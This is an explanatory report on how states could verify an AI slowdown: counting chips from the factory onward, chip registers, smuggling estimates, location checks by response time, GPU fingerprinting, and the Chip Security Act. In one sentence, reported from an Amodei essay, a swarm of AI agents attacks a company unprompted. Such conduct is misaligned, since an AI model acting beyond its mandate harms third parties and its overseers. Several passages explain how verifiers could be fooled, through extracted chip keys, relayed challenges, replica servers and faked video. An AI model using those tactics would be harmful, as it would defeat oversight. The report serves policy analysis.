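# Verifying AI compute and finding undeclared data centres as ways to slow frontier AI development

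## Why a slowdown would need verification, and what must be checked

Compute verification is a set of methods that one party to an agreement on artificial intelligence could use to check what another party does with its AI chips. Compute means the processing capacity that developers use to train or run AI models, or the amount of calculation they do with it. The agreements would slow or halt work on frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, and the parties would be states, above all the United States and China. Researchers concentrate on chips because they are expensive and specialised, and frontier development takes thousands of them (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025).

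### Training, inference and chips

A current AI model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. In training, a computer sets the weights by running examples through the model, measuring the error, adjusting the weights slightly and repeating this a vast number of times. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took, but a company with many users may use a great many chips for inference alone.

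Researchers measure the computation in a training run in FLOP, which are arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, a chip for AI data centres, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Researchers express the capacity of other chips as a multiple of one H100, in units called H100-equivalents. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a training run gets perhaps 40% of the peak speed. At that rate, one H100 would need more than 300 years to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose training compute Scher and colleagues put at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers therefore divide the work among thousands of chips. These chips have to exchange intermediate results constantly over fast links, so they usually sit together in large data centres.

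An agreement might ban large-scale training but allow inference, so that people keep the AI services they already have. But MIRI's *Summary* of its longer study of verification points out that most chips that run AI models can also train them. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and his co-authors also work.) If a government said its chips only did inference, others would therefore want to test that claim. Training compute is also an imperfect measure of what a model can do, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of FLOP. Any limit on training compute would therefore have to fall over time.

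The proposals often refer to attestations, which are signed messages by which a chip proves its identity or state. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside the chip, and the chip uses it to sign a statement of, for example, its serial number and software version. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The method fails if someone extracts the secret key, and MIRI warns that the security of current chips would not stop a well-resourced attacker from doing so and using the key to fake the chip's location.

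A commitment is a short fingerprint, or hash, of a record. Every evening, the owner of a data centre could hand over the hash of that day's log of workloads (the computing jobs that ran on the chips) and keep the log itself private. If inspectors ask for the log a year later, they can compute its hash again, and the result won't match the original if even one character has changed. This stops the owner from rewriting the log afterwards, but it doesn't show that the log was true when the owner wrote it.

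### Why each party would fear cheating

Suppose the United States and China agree to keep all training below some limit. If both comply, the race is slower and perhaps safer. But if one secretly exceeds the limit, it gets better models, and the other is worse off than if it had never signed. Each government therefore has a motive to cheat and knows the other does too. Even a government that would prefer to comply may break the agreement out of fear that its rival already has. Verification helps if it exposes cheating early enough for the other side to respond, and it also lets an honest party prove that it is complying. For this reason, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether states can verify it.

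How much a country could gain by cheating depends on how close it is to its rivals. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They think a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would last until the next closest actor caught up, likely in a couple of years. *America First*, a newsletter post by mtslive, makes the opposing case, starting from the claim that only one country can produce a frontier model. If that is right, the United States could slow down alone without inspecting anyone else's chips. The disagreement is about the size of the American lead, but any lead shrinks while the leader holds back. A unilateral slowdown can last roughly as long as the lead does, and a longer one would need the other side's participation, and therefore verification.

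States could in principle verify a pause without new technology by switching data centres off. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) expects that a treaty signed today would probably mean doing this, with inspectors and satellites to confirm it, and that better tools would let the data centres turn back on. He describes himself as a non-expert, but the plan of Scher and colleagues fits his reading. It begins with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips, and allows wider use as tamper-resistant mechanisms improve. On this view, the tools reduce what states must give up under an agreement, which makes it easier to sign. Harack and colleagues, using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, concluded that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

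### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

The subject moved from research papers into politics during 2026. On 28 July, leading figures from all the major AI developers signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support work on tools for pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, went further and called for a slower pace. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend).

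Amodei's plan has three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. On the third step, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that he conceded a verifiable limit between the United States and China may not be achievable. He also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* (The Indian Express). The Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet, called the whole proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed legislation with speed limits on AI that improves itself, and repeated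 that he considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable.

President Trump rejected a slowdown within days of the September essay, arguing that America must stay ahead of China. American voters may be more receptive. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an AP-NORC poll from early October in which 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly.

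On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Beijing's version calls it an AI dialogue but otherwise has nearly the same wording. It describes an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

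The leaders then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Trump told the summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). The dispute over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

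None of these commitments limits training. The closest thing to a schedule of checks covers only American companies. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would each hire an external auditor by the end of the year, a deadline reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Auditors hired by American companies would give Beijing little assurance. Work on verification between states is further along than any agreement that would use it.

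### The three tasks

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, offer the clearest account of what such an agreement would have to check. Their principle is that wherever enough computing capacity exists to break the agreement, that capacity must be under control. "Enough" means more than a compute threshold, the quantity of compute above which the agreement bans an activity or requires a party to declare it. A declared data centre is one whose owner has reported it and accepted monitoring there. From this the authors derive three tasks, each with its own test of success:

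- **Keep monitored chips from breaking the rules.** The verifiers succeed if no declared data centre carries out a forbidden workload.
- **Bring new chips under monitoring.** They succeed if every new batch of chips large enough to matter goes from the factory into a declared data centre.
- **Find existing chips that are hidden.** They succeed if no undeclared group of chips exceeds the threshold.

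A failure at any one of these undoes work on the other two. If an owner can secretly run a forbidden training job in a declared data centre, even a perfect register of the world's chips will show only where the chips are, not that they are being misused. If new chips leak out of the supply chain, the hidden stock grows every month, and inspectors who found every secret site this year must search again next year. If no new chips leak, they need to search only once, at the start of the agreement. And if that search misses a large hidden stock, its owner can comply in the declared data centres and train elsewhere, so the regime covers only the compute that each party chooses to show.

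The verification tasks differ in what the parties can do when more sophisticated methods fail. If monitoring leaves doubt about a declared data centre, they can cut its power. If they cannot track new chips, they can halt production, since only a handful of factories in the world make the necessary parts. Both remedies are costly but effective. Neither helps with a hidden data centre, because somebody has to find it first. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect detection to fail before the other tasks as compute thresholds are lowered, with sites below about 10,000 H100-equivalents already hard to tell from ordinary buildings.

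Past proposals, however, have focused more on controlling declared data centres than on finding hidden ones. The authors sorted the policies in eight proposals and list fifteen kinds for declared data centres, eleven for new chips and eight for hidden data centres. The counts don't measure how good the policies are, and the authors doubt that research should shift entirely to detection, where progress may be harder. They also assume that each control works as designed, and do not examine the large question of how Washington and Beijing would each confirm that the other's domestic enforcement is real.

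### Where the proposals set their limits

Four of the eight proposals name thresholds: the one by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The last three are from 2025, and the figures for them come from the comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Proposal | Training run banned above | Licence or monitoring above | Processing speed banned above | Licence or monitoring for hardware above |
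|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for further training of an existing model) | 10²² FLOP | none given | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none given | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second | 10¹⁷ FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second |

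The highest of the strict limits is a thousand times the lowest. Scher and colleagues chose the low end because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute as their limit allows, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times as much. The coalition they propose would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

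Limits on hardware accompany limits on training because an outsider can count chips but cannot see the total FLOP used in training. A short calculation converts between the two.

### From chips and days to FLOP

The total compute of a training run is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's peak speed, the share of that peak actually used, and the length of the run in seconds. With the round figures above (10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 40%), 100,000 H100s deliver 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A tenth as many chips would take ten times as long. The last column gives the cost of the chips alone at the 2025 price, excluding buildings, networking and electricity.

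| H100s | Target | Time | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 29 days | $3.1 billion |
| 10,000 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 290 days | $310 million |
| 1,000 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days | $31 million |
| 100 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 days | $3.1 million |
| 16 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 years | $0.5 million |

These numbers are rough. If the chips run at 50% of peak, as Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates, 29 days becomes 23. Newer chips and lower-precision arithmetic would shorten the time further. Errors of that size hardly matter compared with the choice of threshold. Cheats who want to reach 10²⁶ FLOP within a year need a cluster that few organisations could pay for, but a hundred chips are enough for 10²⁴ if they are willing to wait.

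The last row suggests why the strictest proposal sets such a small hardware limit. Sixteen chips would exceed that proposal's monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in 18 days, but would need five years for a training run that it bans. However, 63 such groups, or about 1,000 chips, could finish the banned run in a month if the links between them were fast enough. MIRI cautions that close monitoring of large data centres gives cheats a reason to spread their training over many small ones.

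At the high end, verification is difficult because the world has so many chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If these were all comparable to H100s, a verifier who had accounted for 99% of them would still have missed about 200,000. Gathered in one place, those chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in two weeks.

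## Following AI chips from the factory to the data centre

The best place to start counting AI chips is at the factories. Once the chips leave, they pass to server builders, distributors and resellers in many countries, and each sale makes them harder to count.

### Counting points in the supply chain

Production begins with lithography, in which a machine uses light to print circuit patterns on a disc of silicon called a wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. A fabrication plant, or fab, builds up the circuits layer by layer and cuts the wafer into small rectangles called dies. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, produces almost all the advanced processor dies, which do the calculating. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory dies that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. In the last stage, advanced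 packaging, a plant mounts the processor and its memory side by side on a common base. TSMC dominates this stage too, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative at comparable scale or yield (the share of units that work).

There are few such firms because the work is difficult and the equipment is expensive. A newcomer would have to buy from the same small group of suppliers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the number of plants that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips below 20. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build such a plant covertly today, because it would be too large and complex. If agreements lower their thresholds far enough, simpler chips from smaller plants would begin to matter. Even then, a secret plant would be bigger and easier to find than the secret data centres it supplied.

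Inspectors can count something different at each stage. Lithography machines are huge and rarely move, so a list of them puts an upper limit on how many wafers each fab can process. At the fab, inspectors can count wafers and the dies that pass testing, though a dishonest manager could write off good dies as defective. They can also check chip counts against memory shipments. Suppose one type of chip uses six memory stacks. If memory makers shipped six million stacks for it, the packaging plants should have produced about a million chips, minus some breakage. A plant that hid 100,000 chips would have to account for 600,000 stacks. Chips are first complete at packaging, so this is the natural stage to enter their serial numbers in a register.

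An agreement with China would need the same counts in Chinese plants, because customs records and export licences would not show chips that a Chinese company makes and installs in China. These plants account for a small share of world output. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

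After packaging, Nvidia sells some chips directly to data-centre owners, some to server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, and some to distributors. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain that there are few distributors, but they sell to many small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald consider it infeasible to follow every chip's paperwork and suggest tracing a random sample from manufacturer to final site, though they rate the effectiveness of this check as low. Forged documents and obscure company structures could still defeat it.

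### A register of chips

A register would replace these scattered papers with one list. In Scher and Thiergart's version, data-centre operators tell a central regulator which chips they own and where they keep them, and update the entry whenever a chip changes hands. If the seller and the buyer must both report each transfer, a chip that only one of them reports shows up as a mismatch. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up the register in less than a year.

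The United States has only partial records for tracking AI chips. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, holds licence applications and export filings. These show how many chips a customer has received over the years, but not how many it still has. Only one class of foreign data centre, which BIS approves in advance, must keep inventory logs and report on them twice a year.

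Inspectors would test the register by picking serial numbers at random and asking to see the chips. If a fraction *f* of the listed chips is missing and inspectors check *n* serial numbers, the chance of finding at least one missing chip is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The number of checks needed for a given chance of detection therefore depends on the share missing and hardly at all on the size of the site.

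| Chips missing | Chips on the list | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | about 300 |
| 100 | 100,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 20 million | about 60,000 |

A few hundred checks would expose anyone who had removed a large cluster from a declared site. Small thefts spread across the world are much harder to catch, which is another reason low thresholds are expensive to enforce. These calculations also depend on the owner being unable to borrow a chip from elsewhere in time for the visit, and on inspectors being able to recognise a fake.

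A criminal case casts doubt on the second assumption. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the smugglers had already shipped the real servers and filled the site with non-working replicas that carried the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers. One of the accused posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. An inspector can guard against such replicas by switching a machine on and requesting an attestation from its chip, but this takes longer than reading a label.

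Avellar and Grunewald also discuss having owners send chips in for inspection. The regulator would draw serial numbers at random and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. A chip smuggled to another country would probably miss the deadline. The owner would lose little, since data centres swap out broken chips anyway and the regulator could lend a replacement. The receiving office would need secure storage and staff who can tell a genuine chip from a copy.

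An owner could also hide a working chip by reporting it as scrap and keeping it. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip that does most AI work) at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in the United States, operators replaced about 0.45% of the chips a year. At the same rate, a world stock of 20 million would produce 90,000 discarded chips a year, nearly enough for one of the largest clusters in the table of training times above. A register would therefore need certified destruction, in which an inspector confirms the chip's identity, watches its destruction and signs the record that closes its entry.

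None of these checks covers a chip that was never registered, because its number cannot be drawn. The International Atomic Energy Agency had a similar problem in Iraq in the 1980s. It relied heavily on inspecting particular facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect the country's secret nuclear weapons programme.

### How many chips are missing

Accounting offers a way to estimate what is off the list. Every chip that a factory has made is either in a declared data centre, destroyed or somewhere else:

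missing = produced − declared − destroyed

No government has declared its chips under an agreement, so for now public information about who owns chips is the nearest substitute for a declaration. Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch's data on chip owners for their July 2026 analysis.

| | Millions |
|---|---|
| Produced | 20.2 |
| Traced to a particular company | 15.7 |
| Attributed to China | 1.12 |
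| Other owners, including unknown ones | 3.36 |

The last two rows make up the 4.5 million that Epoch has not traced to a company. Nobody has published a matching figure for destroyed chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten write of 20.2 million chips, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives Epoch's total as 20 million H100-equivalents. The figures are so close that the first is almost certainly also a measure of capacity, rather than a count of the physical chips an inspector would look for. If the average chip had the capacity of two H100s, there would be about ten million physical chips, of which a little over two million would be untraced.

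The remainder of 4.5 million includes chips whose owners have nothing to conceal, such as universities and medium-sized cloud companies that Epoch AI does not track. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) says that the project covers the largest American cloud companies, one frontier developer (xAI) and Chinese customers. For the Chinese customers' chips, Epoch knows the country but not the company. Epoch also relies on company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports, and *AI Chip Owners* describes its treatment of ownership as informal. A government that could demand sales records from Nvidia would shrink the remainder quickly.

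Treating the 15.7 million as accounted for would be the opposite mistake. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is, and Epoch AI has matched only about 15% of the world's chips to particular sites. It also does not explicitly model smuggling, so if a company in Malaysia bought chips and secretly sent them to China, they could still appear under that company's name.

Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, and they take this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is weaker than it looks because the number of missing chips is a small difference between two large estimates. A 5% error in the production estimate alone would change it by a million. The bound also assumes that none of the traced chips have gone elsewhere. Counting chips inside the packaging plants would make the production estimate more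 accurate, and physical inspections would help detect traced chips that have been moved.

Estimates of China's AI compute depend heavily on which chips are counted. ChinaTalk estimates China's supply at 2.8 million H100-equivalents (90% range 1.8 to 4.8 million), more than twice the 1.12 million in Epoch's data. But ChinaTalk measures the compute that China can use, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Those chips belong to someone else, so adding them to China's row would count them twice.

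### Estimates of smuggling

Smuggling shows how many chips can evade existing controls. Estimates are rough because the evidence comes mostly from indictments and journalism. Epoch AI has estimated how many chips and servers smugglers physically moved into China. Its central estimate is somewhat higher than those of ChinaTalk and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, but each is within the others' margins of error.

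In September 2026 Epoch reported that trade data were consistent with smugglers having moved more than $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, that would buy nearly 100,000 of them, enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a month if someone gathered them in one place. The real number is probably lower, because smugglers usually move whole servers and charge a premium. But Malaysia is only one route. The office of Senator Mike Rounds cites reports of at least eight Chinese networks with deals of more than $100 million each, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

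Large buyers have also come under suspicion. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US government put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist on 23 November. If the allegations are true, chips can go missing even after an ordinary sale to a well-known customer.

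Smuggling a chip into China breaks American law, but it would not necessarily break an agreement between the United States and China. If China declared the chip and put it under monitoring, the verifiers would have what they need. China might hesitate to do that, because the serial number would reveal to the United States which intermediaries had supplied the chip. An amnesty for chips declared at the start would remove that reason to hide them, but it would also reward the smugglers' customers.

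### Locating a chip by response time

Inspectors cannot visit every site, so researchers have looked for ways to check a chip's location remotely. The leading method relies on the time signals take to travel. A landmark server, which is a computer at a known location, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. The signature shows which chip answered, and because the random number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

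Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal can have spent at most 5 of them on the way out and 5 on the way back, so the chip is within 1,000 km:

maximum distance = 200 km × round trip in milliseconds ÷ 2

The true distance is usually shorter than the delay suggests, because cables take detours, routers hold up traffic and the chip needs time to sign its reply. An owner can also add delay on purpose, but nobody can make the signal travel faster than light. The test therefore gives only a maximum distance. A quick reply proves that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow one could come from a chip in another country or from a nearby chip on a congested connection.

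How precise the location must be depends on how far the chip's declared site is from the places that need to be ruled out. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 km. A circle of that radius covers an area about a third the size of China, but around Singapore it contains no part of the Chinese mainland, so the reply is enough to rule out that the chip has gone there. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. For a data centre 150 km from a border, the landmark would have to be close by and the reply would have to arrive within 1.5 milliseconds.

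Using several landmarks narrows down a chip's location, because the chip must lie inside all of their circles. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a dense network of landmarks near countries where the risk of smuggling is high. They cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmark servers, which is small compared with a chip maker's profits. The landmarks must be trustworthy, since anyone who controls one can falsify its measurements. An agreement between the United States and China would need landmarks that both sides trust, so American ones alone are unlikely to be enough.

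Avellar and Grunewald warn that cheats could also shorten response times by using private fibre and fast connections. These signals would still be within the physical limit, but some systems convert delay into distance using the speed of ordinary internet traffic, which is well below that of light in a fibre. This gives a smaller circle, but a cheat with a direct private cable can beat the assumed speed and appear closer than they are. A verifier who expects a determined opponent has to use the fastest possible speed and accept the larger circle. Microwave links, which carry signals through the air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, would increase the 1,000 km in the example to almost 1,500 km.

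The checks also cannot begin until someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network, so theft from a warehouse or lorry triggers no alarm until the owner fails to report the chip as installed. A register with installation deadlines would shorten that delay.

Researchers have built a rudimentary version of the method for H100s, and Nvidia has developed its own. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, Nvidia's software measures the delay in communicating with the company's servers and can indicate which country a chip is in. That is precise enough for many export cases, but not for a treaty that required inspectors to know which building a chip was in.

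### Copied keys and GPU fingerprints

The response time shows how far away the answering machine is, and only the key links that machine to a particular chip. Suppose the owner of a chip in Singapore extracts its key, copies it to a cheap computer there, and ships the chip to Shenzhen. The computer answers every challenge on time, so the register still lists the chip in Singapore, and the error will go unnoticed unless an inspector visits or asks for the chip.

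Attackers with a laboratory could probably read out the key from an Nvidia chip, perhaps with a focused ion beam or a laser microscope. Nvidia does not design its protection to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. Scher and Thiergart think better-protected designs would take at least two years to develop.

Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying a chip by its physical quirks. No two chips are made exactly alike, and the small differences affect how fast their parts work. In the paper's test, many processing units on one chip race to read a shared counter and add one to it. Each unit records the number it read, which shows its place in the order. The numbers from many rounds together form a fingerprint of the chip.

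A single fingerprint would be no better than a key, because the owner could record and replay it. The program therefore produces a different fingerprint on the same chip for each starting number, or seed, which sets which threads take part in each round and how long they wait. Before the chip goes on sale, the manufacturer runs the program with many secret seeds and stores the fingerprints. Later, the landmark server sends one of these seeds, compares the reply with the stored fingerprint and checks how long the reply took.

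Tee and Happel tried this on 24 Nvidia H200s rented through a cloud service. They ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For every chip and seed, they used eight runs as the stored record and the other two as tests. The closest stored fingerprint belonged to the right chip in 98.8% of cases. When they used the better match from each pair of test runs, this rose to 100% (95% confidence interval: 98.5% to 100%). In a separate test with 8 chips and 16 seeds, the fingerprints from different seeds were clearly distinct.

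These are good results for a first attempt, but 24 chips is a very small sample. At the lower end of that interval, checking 100,000 chips once would produce 1,500 false matches, each of which might need a visit. A larger collection would also contain more chips that resemble one another. Tee and Happel have not yet shown that fingerprints stay the same as a chip ages, warms up or travels. They also do not know whether an opponent could simulate a chip well enough to forge its answers.

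Timing may be the hardest problem. If the chip moves from Singapore to Shenzhen and a computer in Singapore forwards the seed to it, the detour adds at least 26 milliseconds, which is less than 1% of a calculation that takes 2.9 seconds. The delay would be hidden if the normal run time varied by that much, or if the owner could speed up the calculation by 1%, for example by running the chip above its rated speed. Tee and Happel recognise both dangers but report no measurements of how much the run time varies. A much shorter calculation would make the delay easier to detect, provided the calculation could still be used to tell chips apart.

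Recording the fingerprints also takes time, because the server can use each seed only once per chip. At eight runs per seed, weekly checks for five years would require about 1.7 hours of recording on every chip before sale, and daily checks would require about twelve hours. For chips already in use, inspectors would have to record the fingerprints at the data centre. The method's great advantage over improved keys is that it runs as ordinary software and needs no change to the chip.

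### Ten methods compared

Avellar and Grunewald used their own judgement to rate response-time checks and nine other methods that a government could introduce within about a year.

| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Where the chips are** | | | |
| Checking export documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive |
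| Inspection by fixed video cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, during installation |
| Live video tour directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return of chips | New | High | Relatively invasive |
| Response-time checks | New | High | Not invasive |
| **Who has them** | | | |
| Stricter identity checks on customers | Established | Medium | Not invasive |
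| Audits of those identity checks | Relatively established | Medium | Not invasive |
| **What they are for** | | | |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| Audits of capacity rented out by cloud companies | New | Medium | Relatively invasive |

Response-time checks are the only method rated highly effective that does not intrude on the owner. Avellar and Grunewald would use them continuously as a first line of detection, add periodic video inspections, and send people to high-risk sites or wherever something looked wrong. Video is cheaper than a visit, but the owner could fake the footage with AI. To make that harder, the auditor can ask staff to do something unexpected, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code.

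The ratings apply to export enforcement, where a method is useful if it makes smuggling more expensive. Scher and Thiergart consider a tougher opponent, a state that might spend billions of dollars on defeating the checks. Response-time checks on today's chips deserve a lower rating against such a state, because it could extract the keys. On-site inspections and random returns are more reliable because a person can examine the physical chip, but governments are likely to resist these methods most.

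### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require some form of tracking for exported chips. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026 by 42 votes to 0. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders cleared it in early December for inclusion in the annual defence bill. The last approval came from Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, on 3 December. The Act is not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for the last half century.

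News reports differ on what the Chip Security Act requires. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which follows a congressional press release, describes location verification as mandatory. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the bill does not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off, and that the Commerce Department may waive parts of the rules.

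The committee's text supports the second reading. It gives the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, and a periodic audit at the customer's site would qualify. According to Eastland, the version heading for the defence bill still allows either location tracking or inventory monitoring. The department could therefore satisfy the law without any response-time checks. Laiba Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, adds that "periodic" inspections need not be random or unannounced, so owners might have time to prepare (*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026).

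The chip industry opposed the bill. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

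Nvidia's own conduct now supports Foster's account. On 30 November the company announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States must install its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software collects data from the servers and uses response times to check whether chips are where they should be. It already covers more than 100,000 GPUs (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). That is probably around 1% of the world's stock.

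The software can cryptographically confirm a chip's identity only on the two latest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, not on the H100 or H200. Nvidia has not said when the requirement takes effect or exactly how it will check locations during government audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The company also plans physical inspections after delivery but has not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse (TechRadar, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

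Both the Act and Nvidia's programme serve American export controls, and the results go to American officials. They would give China no information about chips in the United States, where the largest AI companies have most of theirs, and they don't cover Huawei's chips. The Chinese government already suspects American chips of containing back doors, so it would have little reason to accept Nvidia's servers as neutral. A register for both countries would need cooperation from Chinese fabs and access to American data centres, neither of which the Act provides for.

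## Finding undeclared data centres by their buildings, heat and power

A register of chips can show that some are missing, but not where they are. To find them, verifiers have to look for the buildings that house them. A building full of AI chips is hard to disguise completely, because almost all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. Ten thousand H100s and their supporting equipment draw about 10 megawatts (MW), so their owner has to supply that much power and remove that much heat for as long as a training run lasts.

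### What a data centre shows to the outside

Epoch AI keeps a public catalogue of AI data centres, so its analysts have to tell these sites from warehouses and factories. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, they look for a combination of three features in satellite images. The first is cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, usually rows of rectangular boxes with fans on top. The second is a line of backup generators, most of them diesel, along a wall. The third is a substation, which connects the site to the electricity grid. In the United States this is usually an open yard of electrical equipment, while in China it is often inside a plain building with cables coming out of it.

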